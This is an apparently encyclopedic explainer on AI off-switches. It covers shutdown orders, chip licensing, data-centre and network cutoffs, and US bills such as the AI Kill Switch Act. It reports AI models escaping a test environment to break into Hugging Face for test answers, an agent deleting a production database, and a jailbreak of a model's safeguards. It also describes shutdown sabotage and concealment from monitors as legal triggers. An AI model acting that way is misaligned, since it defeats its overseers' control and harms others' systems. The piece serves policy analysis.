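# Off-switches for AI: government shutdown powers, global deterrents and the danger of misuse

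## What an off-switch for AI means

An off-switch for AI is any technical, legal or institutional means of stopping AI systems or AI development on command. The press and the US Congress usually call it a "kill switch", a term borrowed from factories, where one big switch stops all the machines. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that an AI kill switch is so far more an aspiration than a reality.

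Proposals for an AI off-switch differ widely in scale. One security company sells a "kill switch" that stops a single program. Members of Congress want the government to have the power to issue shutdown orders, which are binding instructions to a developer or operator to limit, suspend or stop an AI system. Other people would build locks into computer chips or prepare an international halt to the most advanced AI development. A few have studied whether to disable the electricity grids and networks that AI runs on. Whether any of these measures could stop an AI system depends on where the system is physically located.

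### The parts of an AI system

A trained model is a set of files containing the model weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training to improve the model's performance. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. If the developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

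Stored weights do nothing until a computer runs them. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and it takes compute, or processing power, which in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training takes compute too. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a developer links many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A single copy of the finished model may need only a few servers, but a popular model runs as many copies at once, spread over several data centres. A training run is therefore easier to find and stop than every copy of a model already in use.

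The chips need electricity, cooling and a network connection. Most customers never hold the weights. Their software sends a request over the internet to the developer's service, which returns the model's output. An AI agent is software that does this in a loop. The model's output names an action, such as sending an email or running a program. The customer's software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. Stopping either the customer's software or the developer's service prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has passed a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody still has to check whether the money has gone.

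### Five places to intervene

**The developer's service.** A developer that runs its own servers can block one account, disable one capability, slow the service down or stop inference altogether, while keeping the weights for investigators or a restart. The technical step may take minutes, though the decision may take much longer. A government would act through the company. A US House of Representatives bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would empower the secretary of homeland security to order such steps and require the company to carry them out "as soon as practicable". Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) notes that officials would get no direct access to the servers. Governments can also restrict access through export law. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (2026), the bill's sponsor Ted Lieu said that the Commerce Department had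 already used export-control powers to restrict access to two models from the developer Anthropic because of their hacking abilities.

When a developer stops a model, every product built on it stops as well, unless the customer has a substitute ready. Customers can also stop just their own agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises them to keep the means to "pull the plug", as CIR Magazine reported in *NCSC* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike now sells a tool that terminates an agent where it runs, blocks it from launching again and cuts its access to the customer's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* (2026). It is less clear who should decide to stop an agent that comes inside software the customer bought. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* (2026) discusses whether the vendor or the customer's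 chief information officer should control the switch. Neither can stop a copy of the model on somebody else's machines.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip that reports on, limits or blocks the chip's use. It would work on any model running on that chip, including an open-weight model or a stolen copy. Whoever held the cryptographic keys would control it, which could be the manufacturer, a government or several parties jointly. Designers could make the chip respond within a minute. Shutting down the chip would also stop any other work running on it, such as a rival company's model or a simulation for drug research. Chips sold earlier without the function would be unaffected.

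The operator of a data centre can shut down machines or disconnect the building. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers order this in an "AI security or operational emergency". *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill provides for directions to shut down either whole data centres or only the AI systems in them. Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar emergency power in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026). The option to shut down only the AI systems matters because many data centres rent space to unrelated tenants, and switching off the building could also take down a hospital's records or a shop's payments. Chips stop at once when they lose power, but data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. An outsider who cuts only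 the grid supply may therefore wait a long time for the machines to stop.

**The network.** Cutting a system's network connection isolates it but does not necessarily stop it. A model can go on computing, but it can no longer send instructions to the outside world or copy its weights there. The operator can do this at one site almost immediately. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall. He called doing the equivalent worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". Internet providers and governments can cut off a region, but this also disconnects everybody there who depends on the network. The NCSC's guidance, as Gulf News describes it, also covers cutting only the links between an agent and the infrastructure that runs its model.

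**The infrastructure of whole regions.** If defenders do not know which machines a system is running on, or cannot get at them, they might try to disable everything that could be hosting it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines this for a rogue AI (one responsible for a loss of control) that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. Its options include a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer selected them because a single actor could in principle carry them out at short notice, though for a HEMP that actor would have to be a state with nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. The pulse is over almost instantly, but repairs to a damaged grid could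 take far longer, and meanwhile water pumps, hospitals and food supply would lose power along with the data centres.

Shutting down an AI at the level of a building or region requires less knowledge of the target than stopping it through the developer, but does more damage to everything else. A developer that knows which account is running a dangerous agent can stop that account without affecting other customers. Somebody who knows only which building the agent is in has to shut down the whole building. Good monitoring is therefore very important for any off-switch, because it allows a narrower intervention. Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because they can't be stopped through the developer's service, which leaves only the blunter options.

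### Three purposes under one name

Much of the confusion about kill switches comes from people using one term for three different jobs.

The most familiar use of an off-switch is to stop one misbehaving system. The worry is usually loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Definitions differ on how serious the failure must be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), reserves the term for a failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Lieu's bill sets a lower bar and would cover a system that, outside structured testing, pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without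 authorisation. The definition determines when an official may give an order. Under any definition, the stop should be quick and narrow, and it can end once engineers understand the fault.

A halt is a much larger undertaking, a coordinated stop to developing, and possibly to deploying, frontier AI. Governments might agree to one without any malfunction, because they expected the next generation of systems to be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI worldwide, for decades if necessary, and the "Halt" as the use of that infrastructure. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want to keep the option. They also expect an Off Switch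 to have levels that differ in how long they last and which activities they cover. Coverage matters more than speed for a halt, since one that binds only one country's laboratories leaves the others free to continue.

Deterrence differs from the other kinds of off-switch because it is aimed at people. A state warns a rival that it will sabotage the rival's AI project, or destroy something the rival depends on, if the project goes too far. Barnett and Scher describe a version in which great powers hold each other back this way, which requires each to see the other's progress clearly and be able to interfere reliably before the other gains a decisive advantage. If deterrence works fully, the threat is never carried out. Unlike an engineer stopping a faulty agent, a state using deterrence has to make its threat believable and ensure the rival knows what would trigger it.

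Cutting power to servers can serve any of the three purposes. An operator that does it to its own servers because an agent has gone wrong is carrying out incident response. Inspectors who do it under a treaty are enforcing a halt, and a foreign government that threatens to do it is practising deterrence. Showing that one of these uses is sensible does little to show that the other two are.

### Stop on command, or stop unless renewed

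In most proposals, an off-switch stops the system when somebody presses it. Nitzberg instead suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip should stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Railways have long used the same principle in the dead man's handle, which brakes the train when the driver lets go.

The two designs fail in opposite ways if an AI system, a hacker or a technical fault blocks messages to the chips. A stop command never arrives, so the system keeps running. Under the renewal design, the system stops because the chips don't receive permission to continue. To keep it running, an attacker would have to forge a valid permission or tamper with the chip, which should be harder than blocking a message if the cryptography and hardware are sound.

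Chips that need regular permission messages to keep running can stop by mistake when a message is lost. If each chip needs one message a minute, a data centre with 100,000 chips has to receive 144 million messages a day. If one in a million went missing, 144 chips would stop every day for no reason. In a large training run, chips wait for one another's results, so losing a few can stall the whole job. The designers could let a chip run until it had missed ten messages in a row. This would prevent almost all stops caused by occasional lost messages, but it would also let a dangerous system run for up to ten minutes after the authorities withdrew permission. If the sender broke down for an hour, every chip would still stop.

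Law offers the same choice. A government can rely on shutdown orders, which leave a system running until an official acts and can justify acting, or on licences that expire unless whoever wants to keep the system running can justify renewal. Expiring licences guard better against hesitation in an emergency, but they also give those who issue them far more everyday power.

### Where the positions part

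In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, IT Brew reports. By September, a Senate bill also proposed an "emergency button."

People who take the danger seriously still disagree about whether any of this is wise, and their disagreements come down to three questions.

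For an off-switch to work in time, somebody has to notice the problem, identify the system responsible and decide to act, possibly on incomplete information. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

Shutting down a model also stops the services that depend on it, and false alarms add to the disruption. Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because shutting down a system harms a company's operations and competitive position. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, raised a less obvious problem in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He argued that a federal requirement could become a false baseline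 of safety, which companies would meet and then stop trying to exceed.

An off-switch could be misused. Barnett and Scher, who want one built, list illegitimate power grabs, human hackers and a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI systems among its unsolved problems.

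## The case for letting governments order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would write an off-switch into American law. Its sponsors point out that developers of powerful models have no legal duty to keep a working means of shutting them down, and that no federal agency has a clear procedure for ordering a shutdown.

Lieu and Moran set out this case in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In it, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that a company can shut down a model that slips out of human control. A company could let any means it has built for doing so decay without breaking the law.

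Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, bases his argument on how AI agents pursue goals. If he sends his son to buy milk with $4 and it now costs $5, his son comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank. Lieu argues that AI agents lack this common sense. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, which he finds more worrying than malice. The sealed environment meant to contain them failed, and he expects adequate guardrails to become harder to build as models improve. Somebody therefore needs a way to stop a system after its guardrails have failed.

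He compares the proposed power to the recalls that American regulators already order for contaminated food and defective cars. The comparison supports the principle that a government may act against a product already on sale. It helps less with the details. A shutdown law has to define what counts as a defect, and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose model as precisely as engineers can for a brake, whose faults they can usually reproduce.

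Lieu also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. As he describes it, the question covered only that requirement and not the more contested half of the bill, which would give the secretary of homeland security the power to order a shutdown.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The sponsors' main evidence that the procedure is missing comes from June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which was open to all users, and Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an export-control directive, a US official confirmed (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever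 they were, from using either model. According to Fortune (2026), the ban included Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens.

The directive had the effect of a general shutdown, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that it did not order one. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, and Anthropic said that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. According to the company's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted because it had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said that it had received no detailed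 written support for the government's position.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted them, in a notice that Willison (2026) quotes. Access returned the next day, according to Luke James of Tom's Hardware.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The law firm identifies the authority only in general terms and cites no specific regulation, so it is unclear what the department had to establish before acting or how Anthropic could have contested the decision.

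The episode weakens one part of the sponsors' case and strengthens the other. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models from all its customers on the day it received the directive, so at least one leading developer already had a switch that worked on its public service, and the US government was able to make it use that switch. But the directive suited the problem badly, because it sorted users by citizenship when the danger was a hacking capability that an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one. An order to disable that capability until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards would have matched the concern much better. Lieu complains that officials had to improvise, with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

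Anthropic also wanted a statute. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) quotes the company as supporting a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The abrupt restrictions also caused diplomatic problems. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a POLITICO article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes other governments as increasingly wary of Washington's control over models used around the world. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch".

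### What the bill would require

The draft on Lieu's website dates from 13 July 2026, ten days before he introduced the bill. The introduced version has the same long title in the US House of Representatives record. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also gives the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties for H.R. 9917 as the draft.

Under the US House of Representatives draft, an AI system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it meets three conditions:

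- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to third parties through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Organisations that run or share a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

These conditions also cover companies that don't develop models. A software company that earned $500 million from an assistant built on somebody else's model would apparently have to maintain its own switch. Rep. Ted Lieu said in a CNBC interview, republished by his office as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. That is right for copies that people run on their own machines, but a large cloud company selling hosted access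 to an open-weight model seems to meet all three conditions.

The revenue test creates a different problem because it counts revenue from the previous year, and a new model has none. If "such technology" in the draft means an individual model, Fable 5 would have been exempt throughout 2026. If it means all of a company's qualifying models, an established developer's new model would fall under the bill on the day of its release. The draft leaves this unclear, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could choose the broader reading, because the secretary, acting through the agency's director, must update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

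Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend accounts or patterns of use that the company or the secretary considers risky, and shut the system down. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated controls that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. The draft lists slowing inference, reducing the system's compute, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Suppose a hospital group uses a new model to summarise patient records and run software on its network, and the model starts probing other machines. The operator could first remove the model's ability to run software. If that failed, the operator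 could move the hospitals to last year's model, so the summaries would continue while engineers shut down the new one.

Lieu describes this response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less will do, but the wording is looser. The secretary must *consider* requiring graduated controls and could decide against them. Emergency orders must be proportionate, but the secretary need not try a milder measure first.

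The draft also does little to ensure that the switch works. Companies would have to "maintain a technical capability" but would have no duty to test it, and the shutdown standards that CISA would publish within 180 days are voluntary. Another clause excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed during an emergency could escape a penalty by repairing it within that time. CISA could require drills in its rules, and probably should, because a shutdown mechanism that nobody has tried under realistic conditions can't be relied on.

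### When the secretary could act

An order needs a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
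- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The secretary must determine that one of these "has occurred", but only the item about unintended conduct requires any harm. If a company caught a deployed model hiding a capability from its monitors, the secretary could act before anybody was hurt.

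The clause on unintended goals may set the bar too low, because it has no minimum level of seriousness. Lieu mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026 while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. A secretary could plausibly call that a loss of control, although hardly anyone would want a federal order in response. Excluding such cases would depend on the proportionality requirement and the secretary's judgment.

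However, the secretary could not act on a risk alone. If evaluators discovered that a model already on sale could give a terrorist effective help with a biological weapon, the secretary could not order anything unless an incident on the list had taken place. Some supporters describe a broader bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the press release that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft mentions evidence of a credible risk only in the passage on the graduated controls that companies might have to maintain.

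The bill would probably not have authorised an order in the Fable 5 case, even though Lieu's office presents that episode as one of the two problems it addresses. To issue an order, the secretary would have needed evidence of a listed incident outside testing. Amazon's researchers had shown what the model could do by finding a way around its safeguards, but they seem to have found it by testing. The bill could still have helped indirectly if the rules had required Anthropic to have a way ready to disable only the hacking capability.

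The other incident the sponsors cite is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast asked whether the bill would cover it, and there are three obstacles to its doing so.

OpenAI said that the incident happened "during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking abilities, Roll Call reports. The government could argue that the exemption for red-teaming doesn't apply, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left by the time they reached another company's servers. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the draft never defines, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode was part of the evaluation.

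One of the models was also unreleased and had no outside customers or revenue, so on a narrow reading the bill did not cover it.

The last difficulty is that the loss-of-control clause concerns unintended *goals*. By Lieu's own account, the models were still trying to pass the test they had been set, and only their method was unauthorised. Adam Thierer made a similar point when he told Reason that the system was directed to do something and then did it. He was criticising the bill's rationale, but his point could also serve as a legal defence. The government would do better to argue, if the evidence supported it, that the models had subverted a monitoring mechanism or concealed their actions.

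A shutdown order over the July incident would therefore have been open to serious challenge, even though the bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill looks easy to fix. Congress could limit the testing exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment, cover models that a company uses only internally, and add unauthorised methods to the definition of loss of control.

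### How an order would end

The secretary would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to notify operators and users where it could, preserve the model weights and the system's operating records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would verify compliance, by on-site inspection if necessary, and the secretary would report to Congress.

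A company that objected would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, after which silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

It makes sense that a petition does not suspend the order, since companies would otherwise have a strong incentive to file one just to keep a dangerous system running. But the order has no end date, which is a problem. The draft does not require the secretary to say what would have to change before the system could restart, or require anyone to show later that the danger persists. A developer that repaired the fault within a week would still need the secretary's goodwill or a court ruling to get its model back.

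Violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day, both after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the higher fine is about two weeks' revenue for each day. A developer earning $50 billion a year would lose at most about 15% of its daily revenue, so paying might be cheaper than complying if the order covered its most profitable model. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order would probably do more than the fine to make a very rich company comply.

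On the day Lieu introduced his bill, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a competing one (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act deals mainly with transparency and audits, but it also contains an emergency power (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This power differs from the one in H.R. 9917 on most of the points where H.R. 9917 is weak.

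| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Ground for the order | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Models in internal use only | Apparently outside the bill | Included, as is development |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable on a fresh finding |
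| First stage of challenge | Petition to the secretary, who has five days | Expedited hearing, where the secretary must justify the order |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and criminal liability if wilful |

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows earlier action, but only against much larger dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met that standard by itself. The commerce secretary would have had to find that models capable of such an attack were about to cause far greater harm.

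The FRONTIER Act's time limits are clearly better. They would require the government to keep justifying the order, and a secretary facing a real emergency would have little difficulty renewing it. Orders would also have to state the conditions for lifting them. But Trahan's summary lists no duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism, which is the most useful part of Lieu's bill. The two bills would fit together well, except that the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage the kind of improvisation seen in June 2026, but it would also conflict with the homeland security secretary's power in some of the worst cases.

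### Thierer's objections and the sponsors' replies

Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes have to shut down their own systems, but he objects to a federal mandate. He told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The draft partly supports his point, since a company could lawfully wait 15 days before reporting an incident to the department that is supposed to respond to it.

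The sponsors respond to Thierer's warning about a false baseline of safety by saying that no legal baseline exists today. Whether a minimum standard discourages extra effort depends a good deal on how CISA writes it. Companies could satisfy a checklist of features on paper more easily than a rule requiring them to demonstrate, in an unannounced drill, that they can stop every copy of a model within a set time. Thierer offers no evidence that AI companies currently compete on the quality of their shutdown mechanisms, and without such competition a federal standard would have little to displace.

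He also argues that the bill would slow innovation. His example is commercial drones, where the United States imposed years of approvals and paperwork while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Lieu replied in the CNBC interview that his bill does not slow companies down in building their models, and compared it to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the press release that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers whom their competitors can't.

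The drone example is a poor comparison for this bill, because drone companies had to wait for permission to fly, whereas H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a release. Lieu's crash-test comparison has a similar flaw, because his bill requires no tests. The bill is more likely to hurt innovation by creating uncertainty. A business that builds its product on a model has to allow for the chance that a federal order will remove the model indefinitely, which gives it a reason to choose a supplier beyond the reach of American law.

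Thierer also raises China, whose systems American law does not govern. The draft contains no nationality test, so a Chinese company with enough revenue from a hosted service could meet the definition, though the department would struggle to enforce an order in Beijing. Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are the bigger gap. CNBC described them as quickly catching up with American frontier models, and an order to an American company would not affect a copy of Kimi K3 on a private server. This is a good reason not to expect too much from the bill, but a weaker reason to reject it, because the most capable models to have broken into other companies' systems so far belonged to American developers that a federal order could reach.

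Thierer's remaining objection is that governments could abuse the power. He thinks any government off-switch for a communications technology raises a First Amendment problem, and Reason notes that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of concerns about speech.

### Shutdown rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains milder versions of both halves of Lieu's proposal. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which are classified mainly by their use and include tools for screening job applicants. Once the duty applies, providers must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This gives no official a way to stop the underlying model everywhere.

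Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to wait for an incident like those in H.R. 9917, which makes its power better suited to a case like Fable 5, where the problem was a discovered weakness. But the power covers what companies may offer on the European market, and the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using it. It would be a slow way to deal with an agent that was already breaking into other people's computers.

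California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and all copies of the model under its control. H.R. 9917 is less clear about training runs, since most of the actions it lists concern a system already in use. Under Wiener's bill, the state's attorney general would have had to go to court, because it gave no official an emergency power like the one Lieu proposes.

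Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection resembles Thierer's false baseline, but Thierer was worried about companies doing only the minimum, not about the models the law left out. Lieu's bill uses the same $100 million threshold and is open to the same criticism as the vetoed bill. The threshold does have a practical justification, because a shutdown order is only useful against a centrally operated system, and the most expensive models are usually run that way.

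### Prospects in Congress

The US House of Representatives bill listing shows that twelve members, two of them Republicans, had joined Lieu as cosponsors by 19 October 2026. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and on 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran is to co-chair a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

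Lieu wanted a vote sooner, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January, it lapses and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects him to keep pushing for the bill, and lists Wiener, who won a House seat in November, among the incoming members with their own AI safety plans.

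Lawmakers had not agreed on a federal AI law by 4 December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some wanted certain companies to keep a kill switch, while others put audits, safety standards or incident reporting first. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

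President Trump may be the larger obstacle. He has encouraged the industry to police itself and has objected to anything that might hold it back. If he vetoed a shutdown law, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Lieu would need many more Republicans than the two who have cosponsored his bill.

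## The case for shutdown controls in AI chips

A shutdown order cannot stop stolen copies of a model or privately run open-weight models, but both still need chips. If the chips worked only with permission, a government could halt a model by withholding that permission, even when the people running it refused to cooperate.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the easiest part of AI to govern. Chips are physical objects, so people can't copy them the way they copy data, algorithms and trained models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually in a large building that is hard to hide because it draws a lot of power. Officials can count the chips and work out how much computing they can do. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and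 the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC uses.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule limited to these AI chips would not affect phones, laptops or cars.

Chip controls can't keep a capability scarce forever, because training methods keep improving and developers need less computing each year to reach the same level of performance. Sastry and colleagues accept that methods are improving, but reply that the most capable model of the day still takes more computing than the one before it, so only a few companies can build it. If they are right, chip controls can restrain the development of the most advanced models for as long as adding computing keeps improving them.

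Sastry and colleagues sketch several uses of compute, including remote enforcement through hardware and a rule that several parties must approve a risky training run. The 19 authors disagreed widely about which of their ideas, if any, were desirable.

### How a renewable licence would work

The chip version of "stop unless renewed" is a licence that runs out. A typical design would work like this:

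1. During manufacture, the chipmaker places a unique private key in a protected part of the chip that ordinary software can't read, and records the matching public key in a register. The chipmaker also builds in the public key of the licensing authority.
2. When the licence is running low, the chip generates a request containing its identity and a new random number, and signs it with its private key.
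3. The authority looks up the chip and its owner. If it approves, it signs a licence that names the chip, repeats the random number and states how much more work the chip may do.
4. The chip uses the authority's public key to check the signature. Because the licence names one chip and one random number, the owner can't use it on another chip or submit it twice.
5. A meter in the chip counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives.

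*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes "offline licensing" of this general kind in its plan for a global "Compute Pause Button". The chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the authority, so an operator could bring the licence into a sealed data centre on a memory stick. It makes sense for the meter to count calculations or hours of work instead of dates, since an owner could tamper with a clock more easily.

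The length of the licence determines what the system is good for. Nitzberg's one-minute permissions would stop chips quickly, but a brief communications fault could stop them too. Chips licensed for 30 days of continuous work would keep running through almost any such fault. However, if the authority stopped issuing licences, some chips would run for another month, and half would stop within 15 days if renewal dates were evenly spread. That might be acceptable for a planned halt, but far too slow against an agent that was breaking into other companies' computers.

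An expired licence could also just slow the chip to a speed that is enough to serve existing customers but too low for training.

### Making a training run need several approvals

Large training runs depend on fast connections between chips, so designers could also put a control on those connections. Sastry and colleagues give figures for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that a training run achieves 30% of the chip's maximum speed. At that rate, 128 chips would take about 83 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's vetoed bill, while 40,000 would take a little over three months. Newer chips are faster, but a frontier run still needs far more than 128 of them.

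Chips could therefore leave the factory with full-speed connections only to a small, fixed group of other chips. To link more of them, the developer would apply for a cluster licence that listed the chips and the amount of training allowed. The rules might require signatures from the developer's own government, a foreign government and an international inspectorate. Each chip would check for all three signatures before opening its fast connections to the rest of the cluster. If one party refused to sign, the developer could still use the chips in their small groups to serve customers. The licence would also expire, so any of the three could end a training run by declining to renew it. Governments could use the same system to enforce a treaty.

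*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simpler version of the connection limit. A group of 128 chips would have fast links within the group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry the text that a model produces for its users, but not the gradients, the much larger sets of corrections that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the chips.

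Developers might find ways around the limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is also harder to restrict this way, because producing those attempts is inference, which needs much less communication between chips than the rest of training. A rule based on connection speed would have to become stricter as these methods improved, and would then start to affect ordinary customers.

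### What existed by late 2026

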